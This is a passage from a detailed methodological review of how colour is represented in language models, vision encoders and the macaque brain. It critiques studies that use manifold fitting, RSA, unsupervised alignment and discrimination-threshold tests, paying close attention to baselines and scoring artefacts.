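Tiblias and colleagues mainly applied the method to language models' handling of time. Calendar dates fitted a circle, with December next to January. The team also ran controls with random labels. In a test with durations, random labels lowered the fit score (−log S, where higher is better) from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5.

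However, competing shapes often scored almost equally well. For dates in Llama-3.1-8B, the circle scored 2.21 and the semicircle 2.04, and the team resampled the data 500 times to separate the candidates. The method also tests only the shapes a researcher proposes, so the best candidate may look convincing even if the true shape is not among them.

*Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL*, a computational notebook from the same research group, UKP Lab in Darmstadt, applies the method to hue in a vision-language model. One set of stimuli contains 60 hues, spaced six degrees apart, and the model's activity for each hue has 2,048 dimensions. A circle fitted to all 60 hues scores 0.99999 out of 1.

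This near-perfect fit is not evidence for a circle, because a figure of eight should fit about as well when there are so many more dimensions than points. The notebook nonetheless uses this score to select the last of the model's 28 layers for study. That selection also uses the hues later held out for testing.

The notebook then trains on 48 hues and tests on the other 12. It also cross-validates within the 48 training hues, repeatedly fitting on some and scoring on the rest.

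| Shape | Cross-validation on training hues | Held-out hues | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Semicircle | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Straight line | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The circle ranks last in cross-validation but first on the held-out hues. Results conflict similarly on a second set of 360 textured images, where the semicircle scores 0.60 and the circle 0.53 in cross-validation, but the circle scores 0.94 and the semicircle 0.80 on held-out images. The notebook contains no explanation for the disagreement. One possibility is that the held-out test is easier, because every held-out hue in the smaller set has training hues six degrees away on both sides, while cross-validation may leave wider gaps.

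In the notebook, UKP Lab chooses the circle using the composite score in the last column. The held-out score makes up 70% of the composite. The other 30% rewards closure, meaning a small gap between the first and last hues compared with the usual step between neighbouring hues. The lab includes this term because hue is periodic and it wants a shape that reflects this.

But the notebook measures the gap after applying the linear map. The circle's map was fitted to bring the two ends together, and the semicircle's map to keep them apart. With the notebook's formula, a perfect circle would get about 0.37 for closure and a perfect semicircle almost 0. Even if both shapes fitted the held-out hues perfectly, the circle's overall score would be 0.11 higher.

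Researchers can reasonably use what they know about hue to choose a shape, but they can't then cite that shape as confirmation of what they knew, because the scoring rule would have favoured it anyway. A test of whether Qwen2.5-VL represents hue as a ring needs a rule that can select an open curve when one fits better. A researcher could check the rule on lightness, which is not periodic, or on spectral hues without the purples, which form an open horseshoe in human data. If the rule still selects a circle in these cases, it is biased towards circles.

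The held-out score is the notebook's best evidence because it has no closure term and favours the circle. But a pixel baseline would probably do as well, because a linear map from the three RGB values explains about 99.8% of the variance in position on the hue circle for fully saturated hues. We would therefore expect a ring in the model's activity even if the model had merely preserved its input. Steering, which changes a model's activity to see whether its output follows, is a further check, but the notebook only decodes the changed activity with another linear map and never runs the model on it.

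### Colour structure learned from text

Language models trained only on text provide another kind of control. They have never processed an image, so if their activity matches human colour data, a similar match in a vision-language model need not come from vision.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested three such models: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The colour data came from 51 speakers of American English who had named the 330 Munsell chips in their own words. For RSA, the team took the 18 most common colour terms and compared how similar the models' embeddings of them were with how close the corresponding chips were in CIELAB.

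Most layers matched CIELAB significantly but weakly. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA had Kendall rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.23 when every colour term appeared in the same set of sentences. Kendall correlations tend to be lower than Spearman's on the same data. When the team shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed embedding, also scored 0.23.

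Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from embeddings to CIELAB coordinates, and the scores were much higher. They gave each chip the average embedding of its names, weighted by how many people had used each name. Following Hewitt and Liang, they randomly swapped the chips' CIELAB coordinates and subtracted from each score the share of variance that the map then explained. ELECTRA scored highest, at 0.78, while statistics on which words occur near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72.

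The high scores may come more from the human naming data than from the language models. Every chip's embedding is a mixture of the same 18 vectors, in proportions set by the people who named the chips. Almost any 18 vectors, including random ones, would preserve these proportions, which contain a lot of information about colour. A control that gave each term a random vector would test for this. Swapping the coordinates doesn't, because it also breaks the link between names and colours. The RSA result avoids the problem by using one embedding per term, so it is better evidence that text contains some colour structure.

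Kawakita and colleagues studied models' answers instead of their internal activity, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs of 93 colours that people had rated. They gave the models each colour as a hex code, such as #FF0000 for red. They averaged five runs per model and compared the results with ratings from people with typical colour vision. The table also gives the share of colours that their matching algorithm paired correctly, which would be about 1% by chance.

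| Compared with human ratings | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.4% |

A hex code is a pixel value written as text, which makes RGB distance a natural baseline. GPT-3.5 barely exceeds RGB distance on correlation but matches about twice as many colours. GPT-4 matches far more colours than either colour formula, so its ratings can't be a simple readout of either one. However, Kawakita and colleagues note that GPT-4's ratings may reflect visual as well as textual training data, so it is not a clean text-only control. The ratings also don't show whether GPT-4's internal activity has the same structure.

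Colour names avoid the problem with hex codes. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) put English colour names from a survey by the webcomic XKCD into a short prompt about an object's colour, and obtained embeddings from an OpenAI text model. They reduced the embeddings from 3,072 dimensions to three with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and uses no colour labels. The names formed a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

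The choice of names helped make the loop visible. Modell and colleagues removed colours with low saturation or high brightness, colours named after things such as fruits and gemstones, and some other outliers. Greyish colours would probably have filled the middle of the loop. But neither the filter nor the analysis determines the order of the hues around the loop, so this order must come from the text model.

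In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four language models colours as hex codes and compared the distances between the colours' representations in each layer with human similarity data. In Llama-3-8B, a ring resembling the human colour circle formed in the early-middle layers and then weakened. The match rose and fell similarly in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, but in Qwen-3-4B it briefly recovered in the deeper layers. Singh and Chopra caution that similar geometry is not evidence of human-like perception. Hex codes encode RGB values, so RGB distance would be a useful baseline here too.

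In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six models, five of them text-only, on people's descriptions of colours from two datasets, one in ten languages and the other in six. The match between the models' representations and CIELAB, measured with CKA, was mostly between 0 and 0.2. For the descriptions, it peaked in the first few layers and fell by about 80% by the last. The peak was three to four times as high for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", as for those that did not, such as "dull teal".

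Each model's representations of colour matched more closely between languages than they matched CIELAB. When Loyola and colleagues compared descriptions of the same colours in two languages, the average CKA was between 0.56 and 0.71 at the input, depending on the model, and between 0.29 and 0.56 in the last layer. They conclude that the models have learned more about how colours are described in language than about how they look.

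Linear probes still did well in some of these layers. In the sixth layer of Mistral-7B, a probe distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. A colour probe can therefore be accurate even if the model's overall pattern of distances is far from CIELAB. A researcher who examined only the last layer of these models could miss most of the colour structure.

These findings weaken a match more for some models than for others. A vision-language model contains a language model that may have learned from text that orange lies between red and yellow. Encoders such as CLIP are an intermediate case because captions influence their embeddings. DINOv2 and masked autoencoders are trained only on images, so they can't have learned the order of the hues from words, although they could have derived it from pixel values.

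A sound method should detect a model's colour structure whether the model learned it from images or text, so the source matters less when testing whether the method works. Text-only models are even helpful for this test, because colour names contain no pixel values that could produce the match.

Loyola and colleagues also tested their method with CIELAB coordinates in place of a model's activity, which gave high alignment, and with shuffled or random data, which gave alignment close to zero. Their measure can therefore detect colour structure, and it does not produce a match from noise.

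Researchers could investigate where a vision-language model got its colour structure by comparing its activity for colour patches with its activity for the names of the same colours. Shades that share a name would be especially informative, because text contains little information about which of two similar greens looks closer to a third. If a model matched people's judgements of such shades better than pixel distance did, it would be unlikely to have learned this from words.

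## Comparisons of overall colour similarity

Studies that compare a model's whole arrangement of colours with human data have produced conflicting results. In 2023, Nadler and colleagues found that image networks predicted people's judgements of colour similarity poorly, whereas a 2025 preprint reported a close match for CLIP models. A low score could mean that a model lacks perceptual colour order, or that the method fails to detect it. The second explanation becomes less likely if the method detects this order in a visual system known to have it.

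### Hue order in the macaque brain

Macaques are a good test case because their thresholds for detecting colour are very similar to those of humans. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Bohon, Hermann and colleagues, 2016) analyses recordings from two macaques that were shown 45 hues at each of three luminance levels. The posterior inferior temporal cortex is about halfway along the visual pathway and contains millimetre-sized patches, called globs, that respond strongly to colour. The recordings covered 300 cells in the globs and 181 in the "interglobs" between them.

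The team treated the firing rates of all the cells in a group much like an embedding. They defined the distance between two colours as one minus the correlation between the firing patterns the colours produced. The reference distances were differences in hue angle in CIELUV. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of distances.

| Cells | Darker than background | Same luminance | Brighter than background |
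|---|---|---|---|
| Globs | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Interglobs | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Simulated relay cells | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Bohon and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to distinguish two hues at two of the luminance levels and tested it at the third. It did better than chance with both groups of cells, and better with the globs than with the interglobs. RSA and linear decoding can therefore both detect perceptual hue order and distinguish a population with more of it from one with less.

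The last row of the table limits what we can conclude from a high score. It describes simulated cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. These cells respond broadly, and most prefer one of the four directions along two colour-opponent axes. They match CIELUV better than the cortical cells do, even though they represent an earlier stage of processing.

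Simple geometry explains most of this. If each cell's response follows a cosine curve around the hue circle and the preferred hues are balanced, the distance between two hues that differ by an angle δ is 1 − cos δ. For evenly spread hues, this distance has a correlation of 0.99 with δ, so two opponent signals are enough for an almost perfect score. The real cells are noisier and more narrowly tuned, which would lower their score. A high correlation with hue angle is therefore good evidence that a system orders the hues, but it doesn't show that the system processes colour as the cortex does.

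### Three image networks and a wavelet algorithm

Nadler and colleagues used four sets of images. Their block images show one random colour inside a white border, and their stripe images alternate two random colours. Each "colorgram" is the average of the top 100 Google Image results for a common English word. The fourth set is 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles from the standard CIFAR-10 collection.

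They fed these images to a ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained to classify photographs, and to a network trained for style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. For comparison, they used the wavelet algorithm.

In the first test, a clustering algorithm sorted each model's embeddings into about ten groups. The researchers calculated the share of images whose average colour fell within the region of only one group. For the stripe images, this share was 81% for the wavelets, 41% for the vision transformer, 22% for the ResNet and 11% for the style-transfer network, the same as for random grouping.

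The ranking depended on the images, however. On the colorgrams, the style-transfer network reached 48%, compared with 10% for the ResNet. On CIFAR-10, it reached 19%, compared with 10% for the wavelet algorithm. Brightness also accounts for some of the results. A version of the wavelet algorithm given only greyscale images grouped colorgrams by colour better than the vision transformer did with full colour.

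The second test used block images and compared embedding similarity with similarity in JzAzBz, a colour space that is newer than CIELAB and also meant to be perceptually uniform. The third test used a survey of 100 people with normal colour vision. For each question, respondents saw two pairs of coloured tiles and chose the pair that was more alike. About 12 people answered each of the 200 questions. The percentages in the table show how often the model's choice matched the majority's, and guessing would give 50%.

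| Model | Correlation with JzAzBz similarity | All 200 comparisons | 96 comparisons with only disputed pairs | Other 104 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets | 0.95 | 71.0% | 66.6% | 76.9% |
| Style transfer | 0.75 | 66.0% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| ResNet | 0.50 | 56.5% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| Vision transformer | 0.42 | 46.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% |

Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of their 200 tile pairs because the wavelet algorithm and the ResNet strongly disagreed about them. Using these "disputed" pairs is an efficient way to find out which algorithm is closer to people, but it exaggerates the gap between the two. In the comparisons that included at least one undisputed pair, the ResNet was only about six percentage points behind. Its overall score of 56.5% therefore does not estimate how often it would agree with people about randomly chosen colours.

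Still, the ResNet made some striking errors, such as treating light brown and purple as more alike than light green and light yellow, when people consistently chose the green and yellow. Across the disputed comparisons, the more strongly people agreed, the more the ResNet tended to favour the other pair (rank correlation of −0.21).

The wavelet algorithm could do well on flat tiles just by preserving the input colour. Plain distance in JzAzBz agreed with the majority in 73% of comparisons, and the wavelets still scored 69% when they worked from RGB values. The classification networks scored clearly lower, which suggests that their embeddings had distorted or lost colour information present in the pixels.

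This conclusion may not extend to every layer of every network. The paper's introduction describes a check across all the layers of one network, but the supplement reports only four layers of the ResNet and scores them on how they cluster images rather than on the human judgements. For the stripe images, the share of colours in a single cluster's region rose from 0 in the first layer to 0.12, 0.21 and 0.22 in the penultimate layer, which the main analysis used. Using any of the three earlier layers would therefore not have improved the ResNet's result on that test. The team tested only one layer of each of the other networks, so a different layer might have done better.

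The vision transformer's readout is a particular concern because its embedding had 196 entries, the same as the number of patches in its input. It may therefore have held one number per patch instead of the usual list of features. If so, changing the colour of a uniform area would raise or lower many entries together. Cosine similarity ignores changes that scale the whole vector, so the comparison could have missed colour information that the network had.

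The sample was also small. Besides the three main networks, the team tested only one, which was trained to divide images into regions and clustered the stripes slightly worse than the ResNet. None of the four was trained on captions, by self-distillation or by filling in masked patches. The study is good evidence against human-like colour similarity in the embeddings it tested, but much weaker evidence about deep networks in general.

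### Matching two tables without labels

RSA relies on knowing which colour is which in both tables of distances. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment withholds this information and tries to recover it from the distances. With the 93 colours that people rated in pairs, it works as follows:

1. Researchers build a table D of human distances and a table M of model distances, on a common scale. The algorithm receives both without colour names.
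2. It sets up a "transport plan" T, a grid in which T_ik is the share of human colour i assigned to model colour k. Each colour has a weight of 1/93, so every row and every column must add up to 1/93.
3. It looks for the plan with the smallest mismatch. If it assigns human colours i and j to model colours k and l, the distance between i and j should be close to the distance between k and l. The total to minimise is Σ (D_ij − M_kl)² T_ik T_jl, summed over all combinations of i, j, k and l.
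4. The search can settle on a poor plan, so researchers repeat it and keep the plan with the smallest total.
5. Only now do they restore the names. The matching rate is the share of colours that the plan assigns mainly to themselves.

A small invented example shows why this is stricter than a correlation. Suppose these are the distances among four colours:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
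| Red–orange | 2 | 3 |
| Orange–yellow | 3 | 2 |
| Red–yellow | 4 | 4 |
| Red–blue | 6 | 7 |
| Yellow–blue | 7 | 6 |
| Orange–blue | 8 | 8 |

Small errors that barely affect a correlation can change which of the model's colours best matches each human colour. The two columns have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, which most researchers would call a strong match, but swapping red and yellow in the model makes its distances identical to the human ones. The algorithm would therefore match human red with the model's yellow and human yellow with the model's red, getting only two of the four colours right.

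The method also relies on the colours being unevenly arranged. Six hues spaced equally around a circle have the same distances after any of six rotations, with or without a mirror reflection. That gives 12 equally good ways to match them, only one of which is right, even though the correlation is 1. A low matching rate could therefore come from colours that are too regularly arranged.

The matching rate also gives no credit for near misses. A plan that pairs every colour with a very similar neighbour scores zero, just like one that pairs every colour with its opposite. A vision model that fails this test may therefore still have a reasonable overall arrangement of colours.

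### Sixteen networks and 93 colours

Nipun Wickramanayaka and Masafumi Oizumi applied both methods to vision models in their 2025 preprint. Ehab and colleagues report that the study compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours, and that only the CLIP models matched the human data in fine detail. Igali and Shamoi say, slightly more cautiously, that the result suggests CLIP comes closest to the fine-grained geometry of the judgements.

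One possible explanation is that CLIP learns from captions, which contain colour names, and that names also influence people's similarity ratings. GPT-4's close match with the same ratings makes this more plausible. But CLIP models also learn from different images than other encoders do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

CLIP also has an advantage outside colour. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applied the same kind of alignment to people's similarity judgements of 1,854 objects. One CLIP model matched 26.2% of the objects, compared with about 0.05% by chance. SimCLR, which learns from images without captions, showed no clear correspondence. CLIP's success with colours may therefore reflect a broader similarity to human judgements.

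*Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2025) supports the result for colour with a rather different test. It had CLIP play the board game of the same name, in which players use words to guide each other to a particular shade on a large colour chart. It found that CLIP was generally well aligned with people, though with some cultural biases and inconsistencies. Since the game depends on naming as well as perception, it doesn't show whether CLIP would agree with people about two shades that share a name.

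### Brain scans with and without a task

Similarity judgements require people to compare colours and report an answer, which could affect the structure that researchers measure. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow, to try to separate perception from reporting. The data came from 20 people who saw nine colours under two conditions. In one they only looked at the colours, and in the other they judged how similar each colour was to the previous one.

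Xu compared these scans with 31 vision models, using the layer of each model that best predicted activity in V4, a visual area involved in colour. For each person, Xu used RSA to compare the similarities among the nine colours in the brain with those in the model. The average correlation was 0.020 without the task and −0.010 with it, and 28 of the 31 models had a higher correlation without the task. Xu concludes that the models capture perception better than they capture the effects of a task.

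These scores are too close to zero to support a strong conclusion. Nine colours form only 36 pairs, so if there were no relationship and the pairs were independent, a single correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.17, and an average over 20 people by about 0.04. The 28 models are also not independent evidence, because Xu compared all of them with the same scans. A chance difference between the two sets of scans could shift nearly every model's score in the same direction.

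CLIP training raised the score of a vision transformer by 0.058 and lowered that of a convolutional network by 0.047, compared with versions trained on labels. Xu interprets this as an interaction between training and architecture, but this interpretation also calls for caution because both changes are small and each comes from a single comparison.

The choice of brain regions may have contributed to the low scores. Xu took activity from the whole brain and kept the most responsive points. *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, describes fMRI work in which each colour produced a distinct spatial pattern within each visual area. These patterns were consistent across people but differed between areas, so a whole-brain analysis might blur the colour information that people's scans share. Xu's paper describes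 a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score the data allow, but doesn't state its value. Without it, we can't tell whether the models or the scans limited the scores.

Xu also reports that many models showed a symmetrical pattern resembling that of HSV, the colour wheel calculated from RGB values, but the average human scan did not. Noise could have hidden such a pattern in the scans. As Xu suggests, a useful next step would be to score a simple model based only on HSV hue angle.

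### Why the 2023 and 2025 results differ

Nadler and colleagues' results may differ from those of Wickramanayaka and Oizumi because they tested different models. Nadler and colleagues included no CLIP model, and Wickramanayaka and Oizumi found no fine-grained match outside CLIP. If so, the results are compatible, and both suggest that networks trained only to classify photographs do not closely match human judgements of colour similarity.

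The change of measure is less likely to explain CLIP's success, because Gromov–Wasserstein alignment is harder to pass than a correlation and should have made the models look worse. It could, however, make the other networks in the 2025 study seem less human-like than they would by RSA alone. The choice of disputed pairs had a similar effect on the ResNet in 2023.

The choice of stimuli can change models' scores and rankings. In Igali and Shamoi's comparison with human colour naming, the smaller CLIP encoder ranked ninth of eleven on flat patches but fourth on shaded spheres. The larger transformer trained on ImageNet labels did worse on the spheres, with its score falling from 0.51 to 0.46. When Nadler and colleagues replaced the white border of their block images with grey, the ResNet's correlation with colour similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.60.

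The choice of layer also affects the results, and its effect varies between networks. In Igali and Shamoi's study, the match with human colour naming was already present in the early layers of all eleven encoders. It declined steadily towards the output in the language-supervised encoders, and only the masked autoencoders showed no decline. In contrast, the later layers of Nadler and colleagues' ResNet grouped colours better than its earlier layers. Comparing all models at their final layers could therefore favour some networks over others.

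The difference in models is the most likely reason the two studies disagree, but their results alone can't establish this. A direct test would run the 2023 networks and several CLIP models on the same 93 colours, shown as both flat patches and shaded objects, and score every layer with both RSA and unsupervised alignment, using pixel values as a baseline. If CLIP kept its lead on both kinds of image when each network was scored at its best layer, its training would be a much stronger explanation than the choice of stimulus or readout.

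## Comparisons of just-noticeable colour differences

A model can arrange reds, yellows and blues much as people do and still distinguish poorly between two nearly identical greens. Researchers test this by measuring how much a colour must change before a model, or its embedding, distinguishes it from the original. Human thresholds form small ellipses around each colour. A model's thresholds may match these ellipses in shape, size or both. The shape depends on the directions in which changes are hardest to notice.

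Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Ehab and colleagues found little overlap between encoders' embeddings and human threshold regions. The workshop study *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* found that CIEDE2000, the standard formula for perceived colour difference, predicts models' answers better than pixel distance does.

### From a distance to a threshold

An embedding changes at least slightly with almost any change in the pixels, so there is no natural distance at which a difference becomes noticeable. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, took this point from people. They studied image quality metrics, which estimate how different two images look, often by comparing a neural network's internal activity. Their method has three steps:

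1. They fitted a curve that converts each metric's distances to a shared scale from 0 to 1, using distorted photographs that people had rated.
2. Five observers saw an original next to a distorted version and picked the distorted one, making 1,500 choices in total. They were right 75% of the time when the distortion was at 0.44 on the shared scale.
3. For each metric, the team worked out how large a physical change, such as a shift in the colour of the light, takes it to 0.44.

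The colour test used simulated lights of 20 hues at eight saturations to compare each metric's region with the human ellipse around white. PIM was the most accurate metric for colour on ImageNet photographs, with an average error of 0.005 in chromaticity coordinates. Plain pixel error came second with 0.008, a difference well within the uncertainty. LPIPS and DISTS, which both use a network trained to classify photographs, had errors of about 0.02. No metric was human-like on all four of colour, rotation, translation and scale.

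PerceptNet did worst, at 0.05, and its ellipse pointed in a very different direction from the human one. This is surprising because its layers imitate early human vision and its designers trained it on human quality ratings. A metric can therefore predict people's ratings of many distortions without matching human colour thresholds.

Raw cosine distance may also be unreliable for small changes. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) changed the contrast of 50 photographs in 50 steps and measured how similar the embeddings were to those of the originals. In the four encoders they tested, the embeddings were slightly more similar to those of the originals at step 10 than at step 5. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a possible blind spot, but their contrast formula may be responsible. It stretches mid-tones by about 16% at step 5 and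 only 4% at step 10, so a photograph made up mostly of mid-tones is closer to the original at step 10.

### Encoder regions and human ellipses

Ehab and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold distance. They took 18 reference colours at four levels of chroma (5, 20, 60 and 80) and used CIEDE2000 to draw a human discrimination region around each. They then sampled 500 colours from a circle twice as wide as the region's longest diameter, with 250 inside the region and 250 outside. For each encoder, they selected the 250 samples whose embeddings had the lowest cosine distance to the reference. The score is the number of colours in both sets divided by the number in either:

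IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

G is the set of samples inside the human region, and P is the set of samples nearest to the reference in the embedding. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no samples in common.

Because P always contains 250 colours, the score measures only the shape of an encoder's region. An encoder whose just-noticeable differences were ten times as large as people's in every direction could still score 1.

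AIM-v2, an encoder trained with language, had the highest average score, about 0.22. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, generally did better than the others. However, VGG16, an old classification network, was competitive with much larger recent models. Nearly every encoder scored lowest on blues. Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training methods do not produce human-like colour thresholds.

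The scores are too low for the procedure described. A random choice of 250 colours would include about 125 from inside the human region. The two sets together would contain 375 different colours, so the score would be 125/375, or about 0.33. The best encoder's score of 0.22 would mean that only about 90 of its 250 selected colours lie inside the region, which is worse than chance.

A wrongly shaped region can't easily explain this. At a chroma of 60, CIEDE2000 regions are roughly twice as long as they are wide, because sensitivity to chroma falls faster than sensitivity to hue as chroma increases. An encoder that ignored changes along the short axis of such an ellipse would have a stripe-shaped region at right angles to the human one. It would still score about 0.52, because the samples are much denser inside the ellipse than outside. An encoder that responded to colour at random would score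 0.33.

The scores therefore probably come from a different sampling scheme or formula. The paper includes no chance level and no score for pixel values or CIELAB distance, either of which would have exposed the problem. The table shows how much the scores depend on these details for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The first row follows the published description, and the second and third are possible alternatives.

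| Samples and selection | Random choice | Nearest in CIELAB | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 inside and 250 outside, select 250 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 500 spread evenly over the circle, select as many as lie inside (about 62) | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 500 spread evenly over the circle, select 250 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second case, a score of 0.22 would be better than chance but far worse than choosing the nearest colours in CIELAB. In the third case, it would be close to the maximum for this ellipse. The same score could therefore mean that encoders fail badly or do quite well.

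Another remark in the paper suggests that the samples were spread evenly. Ehab and colleagues write that high scores are easier to reach at low chroma because human regions are smaller there. Under the published procedure, size should make no difference, because the circle shrinks with the region and the numbers of samples stay the same. But if the samples were spread evenly, the score expected by chance would be higher at low chroma, where the regions are rounder and fill more of the circle. In the second scheme, for example, it would rise from about 0.07 at a chroma of 60 to 0.12 at a chroma of 5.

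Some of the colours may not have been displayable either. The purest cyan in sRGB has a chroma of about 53 in the coordinates used earlier, so cyans with a chroma of 60 or 80 have no valid pixel values. A standard conversion would clip them to the nearest available values, so different samples could produce identical patches.

The ranking of the encoders is uncertain for the same reason. If the scores are below chance, a higher score could mean only that an encoder is closer to random. The ranking was stable across hues and levels of chroma, so the score seems to measure some consistent property of the encoders, but that property may not be similarity to people.

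The advantage of self-supervised training also depends on a few models. The paper's list contains 40 supervised encoders, six self-supervised ones, five trained with language and one image autoencoder. The Perception Encoder, one of the strongest, is described as self-supervised in the text but listed as language-based, so reclassifying it could change the comparison.

Ehab and colleagues also mapped the similarities around each reference colour, independently of the overlap score. In every encoder they examined, similarity fell faster in some directions than in others, and these directions changed with hue. In DINOv2 and the Perception Encoder, the directions often aligned with the axes of the human ellipses.

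But pixel values would also produce ellipses. The conversion from CIELAB to sRGB stretches small regions by different amounts in different directions, so colours at equal pixel distance from a reference colour form an ellipse in CIELAB, whose shape depends on the reference. The maps would be evidence of learned colour structure only if they matched the human ellipses more closely than the pixel-distance ellipses do. Ehab and colleagues leave measuring the orientation of the encoders' regions to future work.

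### Hue, chroma and the colours of the environment

A linear probe can estimate thresholds without cosine distance. Researchers train it to distinguish colours from a network's activity, then find the smallest colour difference it detects reliably. Since the probe can give more weight to the parts of the embedding that contain colour information, it may detect differences that cosine distance misses.

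Hedjar, Morimoto and colleagues (2024), in *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, used linear probes to study an unevenness in human colour thresholds. In colour spaces based on the cones' opponent signals, people detect much smaller changes in hue than in chroma for orangish and bluish colours, but the two thresholds are nearly equal for purplish and greenish colours. The team also recorded magnetic signals from people's brains while they distinguished coloured discs. The signals suggested that a hue change in orangish discs was easier to detect than a chroma change in the same discs or either change in purplish ones.

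The team then probed several networks trained to recognise objects or match images with text, and found a similar pattern of thresholds, including the asymmetry between hue and chroma. They also found that objects' colours in several image databases were overwhelmingly orangish. They conclude that the colours in our environment shape the advantage of hue.

This is a more specific match with human perception than a general tendency to order hues correctly. It still needs to be compared with a pixel baseline, because the pixel encoding also stretches an opponent colour space unevenly and might produce some of the same asymmetry.

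Hernández-Cámara, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks*, tested the role of the environment by varying the training images. They trained networks to label each pixel of a photograph by the kind of object it belongs to, using daylight street scenes, underwater photographs or grey versions of pet photographs. They then simulated coloured lighting in the test images and mapped the changes that reduced a network's performance by less than 3%, 5% or 10%.

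The networks trained on street scenes tolerated larger shifts between yellow and blue than between red and green. Their region of tolerance was oriented similarly to the human ellipse around white. The other networks had much larger, rounder regions. Adding layers inspired by neurons' responses had much less effect than changing the training images. Daylight varies mainly between yellowish and bluish, so ignoring such shifts would be useful for a network trained on street scenes.

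However, tolerance differs from a discrimination threshold. A network could detect that the light has turned yellow and still label the road correctly, just as people can notice the change and still recognise the road. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is an analogy.

The three sets of images also differ in subject and in the number of object classes. Training a network on the pet photographs in colour would have isolated the effect of colour from these differences, but the team did not do this.

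Ponting, Morimoto and Smithson (2023), in *Modeling surface color discrimination under different lighting environments using image chromatic statistics*, trained convolutional networks on people's responses in a colour discrimination task with objects under different lighting. The networks predicted human thresholds almost perfectly. Because they learned from human responses, this doesn't show that human-like thresholds emerge without such training. But it does make a basic limit of convolutional networks a less likely explanation for mismatches elsewhere.

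### Answers from vision-language models

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model directly whether two colours differ, without needing a distance measure for its embeddings. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* reports more than 68,000 trials with two such models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models picked the odd colour out of a set, judged whether two colours were the same, and matched colours in groups of three. The researchers then tested which measure of colour difference best predicted the models' performance.

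CIEDE2000 consistently explained the models' sensitivity better than distance in sRGB, in linear RGB or in XYZ, the standard description of light from which CIELAB is calculated. When lightness was constant, CIEDE2000 was enough to explain the sensitivity, with no systematic pattern left in the errors. When lightness varied too, the models deviated from CIEDE2000 along particular axes.

This result already includes comparisons with pixel values, which many studies of embeddings lack. But sRGB, linear RGB and XYZ all describe the input, so the fact that CIEDE2000 outperforms them doesn't show that the models share its finer corrections. Straight-line distance in CIELAB would be a stricter baseline. If CIEDE2000 also outperformed that, the models' sensitivity would have to vary with hue and chroma in roughly the way human sensitivity does.

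The researchers also probed Qwen3-VL layer by layer. At the patch embeddings, where the network first converts small squares of the image into vectors, sRGB distance had an R² of 0.97 and CIEDE2000 only 0.46. They conclude that the human-like structure appears later in the network.

The figure of 0.97 is close to what the architecture would produce anyway, because this first step is normally a weighted sum of pixel values. It is still a useful check that the analysis does not find human colour structure in every case. The 0.46 need not indicate early perceptual structure, since pixel distance itself correlates with CIEDE2000.

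The title attributes the result to inheritance from people, and the researchers suggest that the models acquired human colour space from the people who helped produce their training data, but the experiments don't test this. Captions could explain the result, but so could the statistics of natural colours, as in the studies by Hedjar and Hernández-Cámara. Comparing models trained on the same images with and without text would help separate these explanations.

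A model can also follow CIEDE2000 closely and still be much less sensitive to colour differences than people. If its threshold were five times the human threshold for every colour difference, the formula would still correctly rank its comparisons by difficulty.

*OddGridBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of sensitivity. Models saw grids of 25 to 81 icons, identical except for one that differed in colour by 5 to 20 CIELAB units, and had to give its row and column. Most of these differences were well above human thresholds. People found the odd icon 91% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 85%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.5%, Qwen3-VL-8B 72% and GPT-5 56.5%. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. These results date from before November 2025, so they don't describe the latest models.

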